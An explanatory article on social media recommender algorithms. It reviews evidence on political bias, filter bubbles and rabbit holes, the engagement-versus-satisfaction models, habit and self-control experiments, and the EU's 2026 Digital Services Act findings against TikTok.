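The rightward tilt that these studies found could arise without anyone programming the algorithm to favour the right. An engagement model would produce it if right-leaning posts attracted more reactions, whether from supporters or from angry opponents. On TikTok, the gap remained after allowing for popularity, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation, but the model could still be responding to viewing time, which outsiders can't see. The algorithmic feed in Gauthier and colleagues' trial also contained 58%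 fewer posts from news organisations, according to the newsletter article *Don't Feed It*.

### How more engagement can mean less satisfaction

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) showed in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can promote posts its users don't want even when it isn't putting profit ahead of their interests. In their model, the platform wants to satisfy its users but can observe only what they do. Each user has impulsive preferences, which lead them to view the next post whenever it is tempting, and forward-looking preferences, which depend on whether the time is worth spending.

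A simplified version shows the difficulty. Suppose a session starts with n posts that are each worth v to the user, and each post takes time that would otherwise have been worth w. After that the feed has nothing more of value, but each time the user might stop, there is a probability p that impulse carries them on to another post. The expected number of extra posts is p + p² + p³ + …, which adds up to p / (1 − p). This gives

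posts viewed = n + p / (1 − p)

net value = n(v − w) − w × p / (1 − p).

When n = 10, v = 3, w = 1 and p = 0.5, the user views 11 posts on average and gains 19. If the platform makes the feed more tempting and p rises to 0.9, the user views 19 posts on average and gains 11. At p = 0.96, the user views an average of 34 posts, about three times as many as at 0.5, and loses 4.

The platform could also have reached 34 posts by finding better material. If p stays at 0.5 and there are 33 worthwhile posts, the session is just as long and the user gains 65. An A/B test that counts posts or minutes would show the same result for both changes.

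In the full model, a person's planning side can foresee the wasted time and avoid the app altogether, even though it has posts they would enjoy. Falling retention can therefore be a sign that a platform has relied too much on impulse. But retention may fall late, or never, if people keep expecting that this time they'll stop after ten posts.

The mathematics shows that engagement and satisfaction can diverge, not that they usually do. One experiment provides some evidence that they sometimes do in practice. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them more, but they felt that their time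 was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Their enjoyment means that the tempting choices had value to them as well as drawbacks.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Economists usually give more weight to what people do than to what they say, and there are good reasons to do so here. Survey answers may not predict behaviour, and people may give researchers the answer that sounds better. Someone who says they don't want political arguments but joins one every evening may enjoy arguing. Twitter's own randomised experiments found that people spent more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one. In September 2026, as Australia prepared a law to let people opt out of algorithmic feeds, the head of Instagram called a chronological feed "much worse" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*). That view could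 be right even though Instagram has a commercial interest in it.

Some survey evidence also supports the platforms. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a 2026 poll of Americans in which 46% preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, however, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones. For many of the people who use social media most, then, stated preferences match behaviour.

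People who like the algorithm may use social media more because of it, or heavy users may get used to the algorithm and come to like it. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) favours the second explanation. Age could also explain part of the pattern, since the same article reports that it is strongly linked to the preference for chronological order. A single poll can't separate these explanations. Even among the heaviest users, more than a third would rather have a chronological feed.

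The companies' own practice suggests that clicks and viewing time don't fully capture what users want. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms now predict users' answers to survey questions about individual posts and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve retention. If clicks and viewing time were enough, adding these predictions should make little difference to whether users came back.

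### How the baseline changes the answer

In the German audit, 78% of TikTok's partisan recommendations favoured the AfD, which went on to win about 21% of the vote. The vote is a poor baseline for judging the algorithm's bias, because a recommender can only choose from the videos people post. If AfD supporters had made 78% of the partisan videos, a random selection would have produced the same result. If they had made half, the algorithm would have raised their share to 78%. Without a count of the available videos, the audit shows what the test accounts saw but not how much of it the algorithm caused.

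Two studies of values on social media reached different results, but they measured different things and can both be correct. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured what feeds contain and found that hedonism and stimulation were the strongest values. Epstein and colleagues measured what the algorithm promotes from the accounts people follow and found that it most favored tradition, security and following rules. A feed may be full of entertainment because people follow entertaining accounts, even while the ranking promotes posts that express other values.

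Ranking can increase a group's reach and still leave it with less reach relative to another group. In the Twitter study, ranking increased the reach of British Labour politicians' tweets by 112% over a chronological feed, but it increased the reach of Conservatives' tweets by 176%.

Audits that compare a feed with its own past have trouble separating changes in the algorithm from the effects of outside events. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Elon Musk's posts more than doubled after mid-July 2024, and suggested that X might have changed its algorithm to favour them. But a gunman had just tried to assassinate Donald Trump, and Musk had endorsed Trump the same day, so interest in Musk's posts would probably have jumped under any ranking.

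The chronological feed favours accounts that post often and posts that went up just before the user opened the app. If years of engagement-based ranking have led users to post angrier tweets, the chronological feed will contain more anger too. Milli and colleagues note that their comparison would then understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

A chronological feed is a useful baseline for measuring what an algorithm does, but it isn't necessarily the best alternative. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones false, because platforms could rank posts in many other ways. In the Twitter audit, the engagement-based feed compared less favorably with the feed built from people's stated preferences than with the chronological one. The chronological feed contained less anger than Twitter's ranking, but still more than people asked for.

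## How much narrow exposure comes from the algorithm and how much from choice

Someone whose feed shows only one side of politics may have followed only that side, or the platform may have hidden the rest. A feed can also narrow gradually, as when one video about dieting leads to ten more. These are separate claims and need separate tests, though people use "echo chamber", "filter bubble" and "rabbit hole" loosely for all of them.

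An echo chamber is a group of people who mostly hear from others who agree with them. Messing (2023), in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, traces the worry about echo chambers to a 2007 book by Cass Sunstein, who warned that the internet would let people filter out whatever they didn't want to see. A filter bubble is a narrow range of content produced by personalisation rather than by deliberate choice. Eli Pariser argued a few years later that Google's search results and Facebook's feed were creating filter bubbles. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes a rabbit hole as a process in which successive recommendations draw someone into an increasingly narrow, and sometimes more extreme, stream of content.

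Researchers can look for an echo chamber by measuring how much the audiences for different news overlap. An echo chamber can form without an algorithm, since a person's friends may all vote the same way. To look for a filter bubble, researchers have to compare what the algorithm showed with what it could have shown. A rabbit hole develops over time, so they have to follow an account from one recommendation to the next to detect it.

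### Available, shown and clicked on Facebook

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), researchers at Facebook, were the first to try to separate the effects of ranking and choice at scale. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, they studied 10.1 million US users and compared the news that people's friends shared, the news that appeared in their feeds, and the news they clicked on. They attributed any drop in opposing views between what friends shared and what appeared in the feed to ranking, and any further drop between the feed and the clicks to the user's choice. They concluded that individual choice did more than ranking to limit people's exposure to opposing views. Facebook (2015) acknowledged in its announcement that the feed was slightly more aligned with a person's ideology.

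Critics objected that the study ignored Facebook's friend recommendations, which help determine whose posts are available to users. Messing, who worked at Facebook at the time, later acknowledged that the paper had also disregarded how the interface influences what people do. Clicks depend partly on where the ranking places a post, so some of what this method counts as choice may be position bias.

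In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) applied the method on a much larger scale, using aggregated data on 208 million US users around the 2020 election. They found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news. The separation was greater in the news people saw than in the news available to them, and greater still in the news they engaged with. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had marked as false circulated among that audience.

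These results show an echo chamber, at least on the right. Whether they also show a filter bubble depends on a technical choice. The study's measure of segregation runs from 0, when both sides use the same sources equally, to 1, when they share none. It can be written as

segregation = average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives view − the same average for what liberals view.

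Suppose YouTube receives 100 visits from conservatives and 100 from liberals. If researchers treat the whole website as one source, both groups visit a source whose audience is 50% conservative, so segregation is 0. But suppose those visits went to two videos, one with 90 conservative viewers and 10 liberal ones, and the other with the reverse. If researchers treat each video as a source, the audience is 82% conservative for the average conservative visit (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 18% conservative for the average liberal visit, so segregation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

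When González-Bailón and colleagues grouped stories by website, segregation rose after ranking. When they used individual web addresses, segregation was much higher throughout but hardly changed. In *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter to *Science*, Messing argued that individual web addresses are the right measure and that ranking therefore didn't increase segregation overall. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking increased segregation in posts from users and pages but greatly reduced it in posts from groups, which the overall figure hides. Ranking also increased segregation among the people most interested in politics and enlarged the uniformly conservative cluster.

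Messing seems right about the average, since grouping by website hides the separation the study set out to measure. But the reply shows that an average near zero can hide differences between users, since someone who read mostly posts from pages had a different experience from someone who read mostly posts from groups. Removing false stories could also affect the figures by making a liberal's feed more one-sided. Messing found that ranking showed both sides more liberal content than was available to them, and suspects that this is partly because Facebook demoted more conservative posts for breaking its rules.

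Both sides of this exchange agree that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may have influenced which posts were available to users. If so, comparing the available posts with those shown in the feed misses some of the platform's influence. Facebook has also added many more posts from strangers since 2020, so there are now more posts to rank.

### Search results and the links people follow

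On a search engine, the user chooses twice, by typing a query and then clicking on a result. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson et al., 2022) compared the news in people's search results with the news they engaged with, in 2018 and 2020. Differences in what Google showed to people of different parties were small and inconsistent, and people's queries and demographics explained at least part of them. In 2018, for example, people aged 65 and over saw more right-leaning news than those aged 18 to 24.

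The differences in engagement were more consistent. The researchers controlled for queries and demographics, and scored news on a scale where negative numbers mean left-leaning sources. Strong Democrats engaged with news that scored 0.10 lower than independents' news in 2018 and 0.03 lower in 2020, while strong Republicans engaged with news that scored 0.10 and 0.08 higher than independents' news. Right-leaning users also followed more right-leaning links from Google than independents did, even after controlling for users' queries. This is good evidence against Pariser's claim as it applied to Google, although a biased query can still produce biased results for anyone who types it.

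Google Search may even make the audiences of news sites more politically mixed. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how much the visitors to each news site varied on it. The average variance was 2.92 for visits made without Google and 3.59 for visits through Google Search. This doesn't show that any one person read both sides.

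### Bots with real people's histories

YouTube raises the rabbit-hole question more directly because each video comes with suggestions for the next. In early audits, researchers had bots or people browse the site under fixed rules, such as always clicking on a recommendation, and found that the recommendations were ideologically biased. Studies of real viewers' browsing found no general increase in "radical" viewing over time or during long sessions. Researchers could not tell from the audits what a real person would have watched otherwise, or from the browsing records what YouTube had recommended.

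Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took viewing histories from a US panel of desktop users and gave each history to four bots, which watched the same 60 videos so that YouTube would see four identical viewers. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The second always clicked on the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers calculated

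preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos.

A positive number means that the person watched more partisan material than someone who only followed the recommendations would have. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and grew with the amount of far-right material in their history. For the top sidebar suggestion, having 30 more far-right videos in the history was associated with a gap about 0.09 wider, slightly more than one standard deviation of the videos' partisan scores. Recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots went deeper. Results were similar for people who watched mainly far-left content.

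This doesn't necessarily contradict the audits. Suppose a neutral video scores 0, a user's own choices average 0.20 and the recommender's picks average 0.12. An audit would correctly show that the recommendations are biased, and the counterfactual comparison would show that they are more moderate than the user's own choices. Some audits also used bots trained on more extreme material than any real person watches.

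The gap doesn't measure preference alone, because the real users also saw YouTube's suggestions, and some of the videos they watched had been recommended to them. The experiment compares ordinary use with always following the recommendations, so it can't show what people would have watched without a recommender. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019 and said that this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%, so the results don't refute claims about earlier years. The bots covered months of viewing in two or three days, and none of the data came from phones.

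In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to watching videos from a moderate user's history. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but the homepage still showed a few after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage change more slowly but didn't affect how fast the sidebar changed. Someone who changes their mind can therefore change their YouTube recommendations fairly quickly by watching other videos.

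### Replacing personalisation with random posts

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, which removed personalisation for some users of a TikTok-like Indian platform that the paper calls TipTop. From February to December 2023, a random 1% of the platform's roughly 200 million users, about 2 million people, received posts drawn at random from everything available in their language. Another 6 million kept the normal feed. Few people on TipTop follow other accounts, so the random feed didn't reflect earlier choices the way a chronological feed does.

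Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-language users and used Google's Perspective software to identify "toxic" posts, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Kalra was mainly concerned with abuse of India's Muslim minority. In the first month, users with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. They viewed 14% fewer posts overall, so roughly half of the drop in toxic views came from using the app less, and the rest from a less toxic feed.

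The average conceals opposite changes. The table shows the number of toxic posts viewed in a month by users grouped by their earlier exposure.

| Earlier exposure to toxic posts | Personalised feed | Random feed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest fifth of users | 10 | 13 |
| All users | 19 | 14 |
| Highest fifth of users | 38 | about 19 |

Personalisation protected some people from toxic posts and showed others far more than they would have seen by chance. The heaviest viewers saw about twice as many toxic posts with the algorithm as without it. Part of the difference arose because they viewed 23% fewer posts without the algorithm, the largest drop of any group, but the toxic share of what they saw also fell by about a third. So the algorithm narrowed their exposure towards what they had already been watching.

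People stayed interested in toxic posts after the algorithm stopped supplying them. They viewed 27% fewer but shared only 20% fewer, and the chance that they would share a toxic post they had seen rose by 18%. They also searched more often, and the heaviest viewers reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra interprets this as people seeking out what they had lost. Search can't explain much of the sharing, because posts found that way made up only 0.004% of shares. People may also have had a rough number of toxic posts they wanted to share, and found them among the fewer they saw.

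Both readings suggest that tastes changed little during the experiment. In Kalra's model, a 1% cut in exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. But the users had already formed their habits on the personalised feed, so the experiment can't show whether the algorithm helped create their taste for hateful posts.

### The small group that looks for extreme content

In a 2024 *Nature* article, Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that public debate has exaggerated the average person's exposure to false and inflammatory content. They wrote that most people see little of it, and that most exposure is concentrated in a small fringe of users who already want it. They concluded that platforms should be held accountable for exposure in this fringe, where consumption and the risk of real-world harm are highest.

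The YouTube data fit the first part of this argument. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found heavy far-right viewing in just over 1% of the viewing histories they studied, and mostly centrist viewing in about 66%. The two papers aren't fully independent, since Duncan Watts is an author of both. The Indian data support the argument less clearly. Even the fifth of users with the lowest earlier exposure saw 10 toxic posts a month, although Kalra's definition of "toxic" includes much milder material than extremism.

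Even a small share of a large platform's users can be a large number of people. YouTube has over 250 million active users in the US, so 1% of them would be about 2.5 million. A recommender can also make extreme content easier to find for people who already seek it out. Choice better explains what someone sees when they subscribe to a far-right channel than when they pause on a sad video.

### Depression and self-harm on TikTok

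The human rights organisation Amnesty International has tested what TikTok shows to accounts that engage with mental-health videos. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, describes how, in less than an hour, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some expressing suicidal thoughts. Dittmer works on this issue for Amnesty, which campaigns for changes to TikTok. The tests show that the feed can do this to accounts that behave as the test accounts did, but not how many teenagers behave that way or what those teenagers would have looked for on their own.

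The European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a similar conclusion on 6 November 2026. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it announced that TikTok had probably broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, by failing to assess and reduce the risk of rabbit holes. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation and body image. It had made a separate preliminary finding about addictive design in February.

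*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One video about what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but officials argued that the damage comes from seeing hundreds of them. Removing individual videos wouldn't solve this, because none of them breaks a rule.

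The Commission also found that TikTok's remedies don't work well: refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. If correct, this is the strongest evidence here that choice doesn't explain rabbit holes, because the user has explicitly asked for something else. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what people say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so outside researchers can't yet check the finding.

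TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" in a reply that Dittmer quotes from the legal news service MLex. The company said it has a strong record of protecting users and gives them direct control over what they see. TikTok can examine the evidence and contest the preliminary finding. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

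In its 2025 report to the EU, TikTok accepts that repeatedly viewing what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm well-being even when every video follows its rules. It uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos, but Isola points out that the report doesn't specify how much repetition these models allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed, but that figure can't show whether dispersion works on permitted videos.

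TikTok may have better evidence. Martin reports that when the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, it left about 10% of its users without them as a control group. That group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A single death can't establish what the feed caused, but comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they reduced harm.

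### How a few people can be led far while the average barely moves

A simple model shows how a recommender could have almost no effect on most people and a large one on a few. Suppose 1% of everyone's feed is about some distressing subject. After each update, the system multiplies the odds of showing that subject by r, the user's engagement with it relative to other videos. The odds are the share of the feed on the subject divided by the share on everything else, so after n updates

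odds = starting odds × rⁿ.

If a user tends to skip these videos and r is 0.8, their share falls from 1% to about 0.1% after ten updates. If another user lingers on them and r is 1.5, their share rises to 37% after ten updates and 97% after twenty. If one user in a hundred lingers and the rest skip, the average share across all users after ten updates is about 0.5%, half of what it was at the start. Researchers who measured only the average would correctly conclude that personalisation had reduced exposure to the subject, even though distressing videos now made up more than a third of the feed for 1% of users.

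In real feeds, people get bored, which lowers r, and platforms add variety or limit repetition. On YouTube, something seems to have been pulling political recommendations back towards the centre by 2023. But the Indian experiment found the same general pattern. Personalisation lowered exposure to toxic posts for the people least interested in them and raised it for those most interested.

In the model there is no single correct way to divide the 37% between the algorithm and the user, because the share would have stayed at 1% either without personalisation or if the user had reacted to these videos as they did to any others. The platform can decide which reactions count. Someone who lingers on videos about self-harm and then taps "not interested" has an r above 1 if the system relies on viewing time, and below 1 if it relies on the request.

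Ordinary experiments are poorly suited to studying small groups of users. A trial with 3,000 participants would include about 30 from a group that makes up 1% of users. Even if the feed worsened their mood by one standard deviation, the trial's average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues oversampled to address this, but still found only 17 histories in their heaviest far-right group.

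## How feeds prolong use

Ranking affects both what people see and how long they stay, but it works alongside three features that do not rank content. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom, so the feed has no end at which to stop. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap, so the session continues unless the user stops it. Notifications bring people back after they leave. A platform could add all three to a chronological feed or a feed of random videos.

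Daily use is the product of three quantities:

minutes per day = visits per day × posts per visit × minutes per post.

Notifications mainly raise the number of visits, while infinite scroll and autoplay mainly raise the number of posts per visit. A better recommender can raise both, because people also open an app more often when they expect to find something good there. A platform may also use a recommender to choose which notifications to send, so the effects of notifications and recommenders overlap somewhat.

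### Switching personalisation off

The random feed on the Indian platform TipTop isolates the recommender's effect fairly well, because the rest of the app stayed the same. Time spent fell by 35%, about five minutes a day, while posts viewed fell by 14%. Kalra's figures therefore imply that the average time per post fell by about a quarter (0.65 / 0.86 ≈ 0.76), so personalisation had increased both the number of posts people viewed and the time they spent on each. However, random posts are an extreme comparison, and even a simple list of popular videos would probably have kept people longer. We therefore can't infer from the 35% drop what happens when a platform makes a good recommender slightly weaker.

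*For you vs. for everyone* tested a milder change with 88 TikTok users, who spent one week on their normal feed and the next on a less personalised one. In the second week, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it, regulated their use better and enjoyed it less. Everyone had the two feeds in the same order, so some of the change could come from the novelty of the second feed or from taking part in a study. A preregistered trial described in *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* is better suited to this question, with 700 users and a control group that keeps personalisation on.

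Small changes to a ranking can also increase use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment on a short-video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations, about one video per user per day. Total use rose by about 2% during the week of the change, and use at night rose by nearly 15%. If views rose in line with total use, each changed recommendation led to about eight extra views. For comparison, the paper cites experiments in which use fell by roughly 20–50% when people gave up Facebook or moved to a chronological feed. Some of the increase in engagement lasted several weeks. People may have formed a habit of watching at night, or the recommender may have learned from the extra viewing and recommended more similar videos.

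### Habit, self-control and addiction

People who call an app addictive may mean that they open it out of habit, that they use it more than they intend to, or that they have a disorder. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) uses definitions from economics, in which an app is habit-forming if using it today makes someone want to use it more tomorrow. People have a self-control problem if they use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. Habits can be harmless, for example when someone has learned where to find good videos. But they make a self-control problem worse, because each evening of unplanned scrolling makes the next one more likely.

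People with a clinical addiction have difficulty stopping and carry on despite harmful consequences. The DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but doesn't recognise social media addiction. Many researchers measure "addictive" social media use with questionnaires adapted from those for established addictions, which can make ordinary behaviour look like an illness.

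It is hard to tell from rising use alone whether people have formed a habit. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) describes a Washington Post project with 800 American TikTok users. Over five months, light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. The light users may have formed a habit, but the recommender was also learning their tastes, and some of them may have started the project when they were using TikTok less than usual.

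### Paying people to cut back, and letting them set limits

Allcott and colleagues used an experiment to separate habit from self-control. In spring 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so its figures for "social media" include some ordinary browsing.

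The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus for using these apps less over three weeks, at $2.50 for each hour saved. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, both groups faced the same incentives, so any remaining difference had to come from the earlier cut. The evidence for habit is that the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

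Participants knew about the bonus three weeks before it began. Someone who took their own habits into account would have started cutting back early to make the paid weeks easier. Participants hardly did this, and their response was about 12% of what the researchers' model predicts for people who plan ahead in this way. Yet they correctly predicted that the bonus would keep reducing their use after it ended, so they seem to have understood their habits without acting on that knowledge.

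To measure self-control, the researchers let a separately chosen 60% of participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override a limit immediately. Participants weren't paid to use the limits. Even so, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end, which people who always use an app exactly as much as they plan would have no reason to do. Average use in the group offered limits fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks. People without the bonus or limits also underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even just after a reminder of their past use, so they were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

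### How 24 minutes became 48

The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day, about half that amount. The rest of the estimate comes from a model of habit.

The bonus results determine how strong the habit is in this model. A cut of 56 minutes a day led to a cut of 19 in the next three-week period, so each minute carries over about 0.34 minutes (19 / 56). The 12-minute gap in the period after that shows how fast the effect fades. Part of this gap comes from the 19-minute cut and part from what remains of the 56-minute one:

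0.34 × 19 + 0.10 × 56 ≈ 12.

A minute of use therefore adds 0.34 minutes to the next period, 0.10 to the one after, then 0.03 and so on, for a total of about 0.49. Suppose temptation directly adds 24.3 minutes to every day. In the long run, the total extra use T also includes the habit that T itself has built up:

T = 24.3 + 0.49 × T

T = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48.

This estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation. If they removed only some of it, the true figure is higher. The estimate also assumes that habits fade at a constant rate, and nobody tracked participants long enough to check. The limits may also have worked unusually well here because the surveys guided people through setting them.

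Substitution is a bigger problem for interpreting the result as wasted screen time. About half the time the limits removed, or 12 minutes a day, went to other apps on the phone, where people were less likely to have set limits. The bonus caused no detectable shift of this kind, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

People also vary widely around this average. In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They note that short video has grown a great deal since 2020, so the figures may be different now. Because a time limit blocks a whole app, the experiment can't show how many of the 48 minutes are due to the recommender and how many to autoplay, messages from friends or boredom.

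### Is it like a drug?

Some researchers have looked for signs of addiction in the brain. *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* describes a 2021 experiment in which Su and colleagues scanned 30 TikTok users while they watched clips from their own feeds and clips that TikTok recommends to new users. The personalised clips produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a group of brain regions associated with mind-wandering and thinking about oneself. Those parts also became more closely coupled with areas that process sight and sound. A second paper by the team used the same 30 people, so it isn't a replication.

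*Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* is mainly a study of rodents but includes a similar comparison in people. Personalised and randomly assembled TikTok clips activated similar brain regions, some more strongly when the clips were personalised. This suggests that people respond more to clips chosen for them. That would be true of any good recommendation, so we can't infer from it whether the viewers were addicted.

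*Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds* (Setionago, 2026) describes a newer experiment on self-control by Su's group, in which 56 young adults watched short videos and could skip any they didn't like. During the videos they watched to the end, activity in two brain regions involved in self-control fell below baseline. This fits the idea that people stop monitoring themselves when absorbed, though an absorbing film might have the same effect. The experiment also didn't compare personalised clips with general ones.

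*Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?* (Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues, 2026) tested the comparison with drugs more directly. According to a leading theory, addicted people come to want a drug more without liking it more. To measure wanting, the researchers let people choose whether to make an effort to earn time on an app. In the first experiment, 95 people were no more willing to work for TikTok than for Netflix. In the second, 122 people who described themselves as addicted to TikTok were no more willing to work for it than 113 people who didn't.

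The evidence that there was no difference is fairly weak. The first result was about three times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, and the second only 1.5 times as likely. The test may also miss some differences, since people liked TikTok much less when the researchers removed its colour and sound but were just as willing to work for it. It also measures whether people want to start watching, whereas infinite scroll and autoplay make it harder to stop. The study is therefore evidence against a drug-like craving for TikTok, but someone without such a craving could still spend a whole evening on the app.

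### Users who would prefer that nobody had the app

Some people use social media because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students first priced leaving alone, then leaving when other participants at their university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants, including themselves, to lose access together. Their answers could affect what really happened, which gave them a reason to be honest.

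| Average value to active users of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| Other participants leave | $39 | $37 |
| All participants leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative numbers mean that the average user would pay for everyone to lose access. Among active users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram would pay something for this. Taken at face value, the TikTok figures imply that the average user would be $79 worse off losing the app alone than losing it along with everyone else ($55 + $24). When the researchers asked people why they still used an app they would rather see gone, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

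Someone with perfect self-control could still be caught in this "collective trap", wishing that TikTok didn't exist but sensibly continuing to use it. A time limit wouldn't help that person, but an agreement among friends to leave together might.

Students may have given negative values because they enjoy the thought of punishing a technology company or dislike seeing others on their phones. When the researchers ran the same test with map apps, people still valued them even if everyone would lose access, so the method doesn't produce negative values for every app. But only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who dislike social media may have been more willing to join. The large-scale deactivation was also only a possibility, and participants put its chances at about 45% for Instagram.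 Those who thought it more likely gave more negative values, which suggests that doubt about it didn't create the result.

### When longer use is a good sign

Longer use can be good for people, as when someone discovers a good cookery channel on YouTube. Some of the evidence above fits this view. TikTok users enjoyed the app less when it was less personalised, and people on TipTop left when their feeds became random. People can also use a platform too much and still be much better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users, but they also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

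Bursztyn and colleagues' objection applies to those estimates of value, because researchers usually ask how much people would need to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else keeps it. For TikTok, the estimate was $55 when people were asked this, and −$24 when they were asked about giving it up along with others.

Time spent doesn't distinguish good recommendations from merely tempting ones, so Allcott and colleagues suggest asking what people would choose in advance. People who know about a feature will want to leave themselves more time for the app if the feature is merely entertaining, but will want to restrict their future use if it worsens a self-control problem. A platform could test this by letting people choose today whether tomorrow's feed will have autoplay. The answer may differ between people, or even within one person. In the study of 88 TikTok users, less personalisation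 brought both better self-regulation and less enjoyment.

### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalised recommender system as addictive features. The Commission argues that constant new content puts users' brains into "autopilot mode", but its legal case rests more on TikTok's duty to assess and reduce risks. It says TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

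The Commission also found that TikTok's time-management tools don't seem to work because users can easily dismiss them, and that parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. The American experiment gives some support to the finding about easily dismissed tools. Its limits reduced use, and most of them either made people wait for extra time or didn't allow any. But participants chose their own limits, so the result may not apply to breaks that a regulator imposes on everyone.

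TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In earlier cases under the same law, appeals have taken a year or more.

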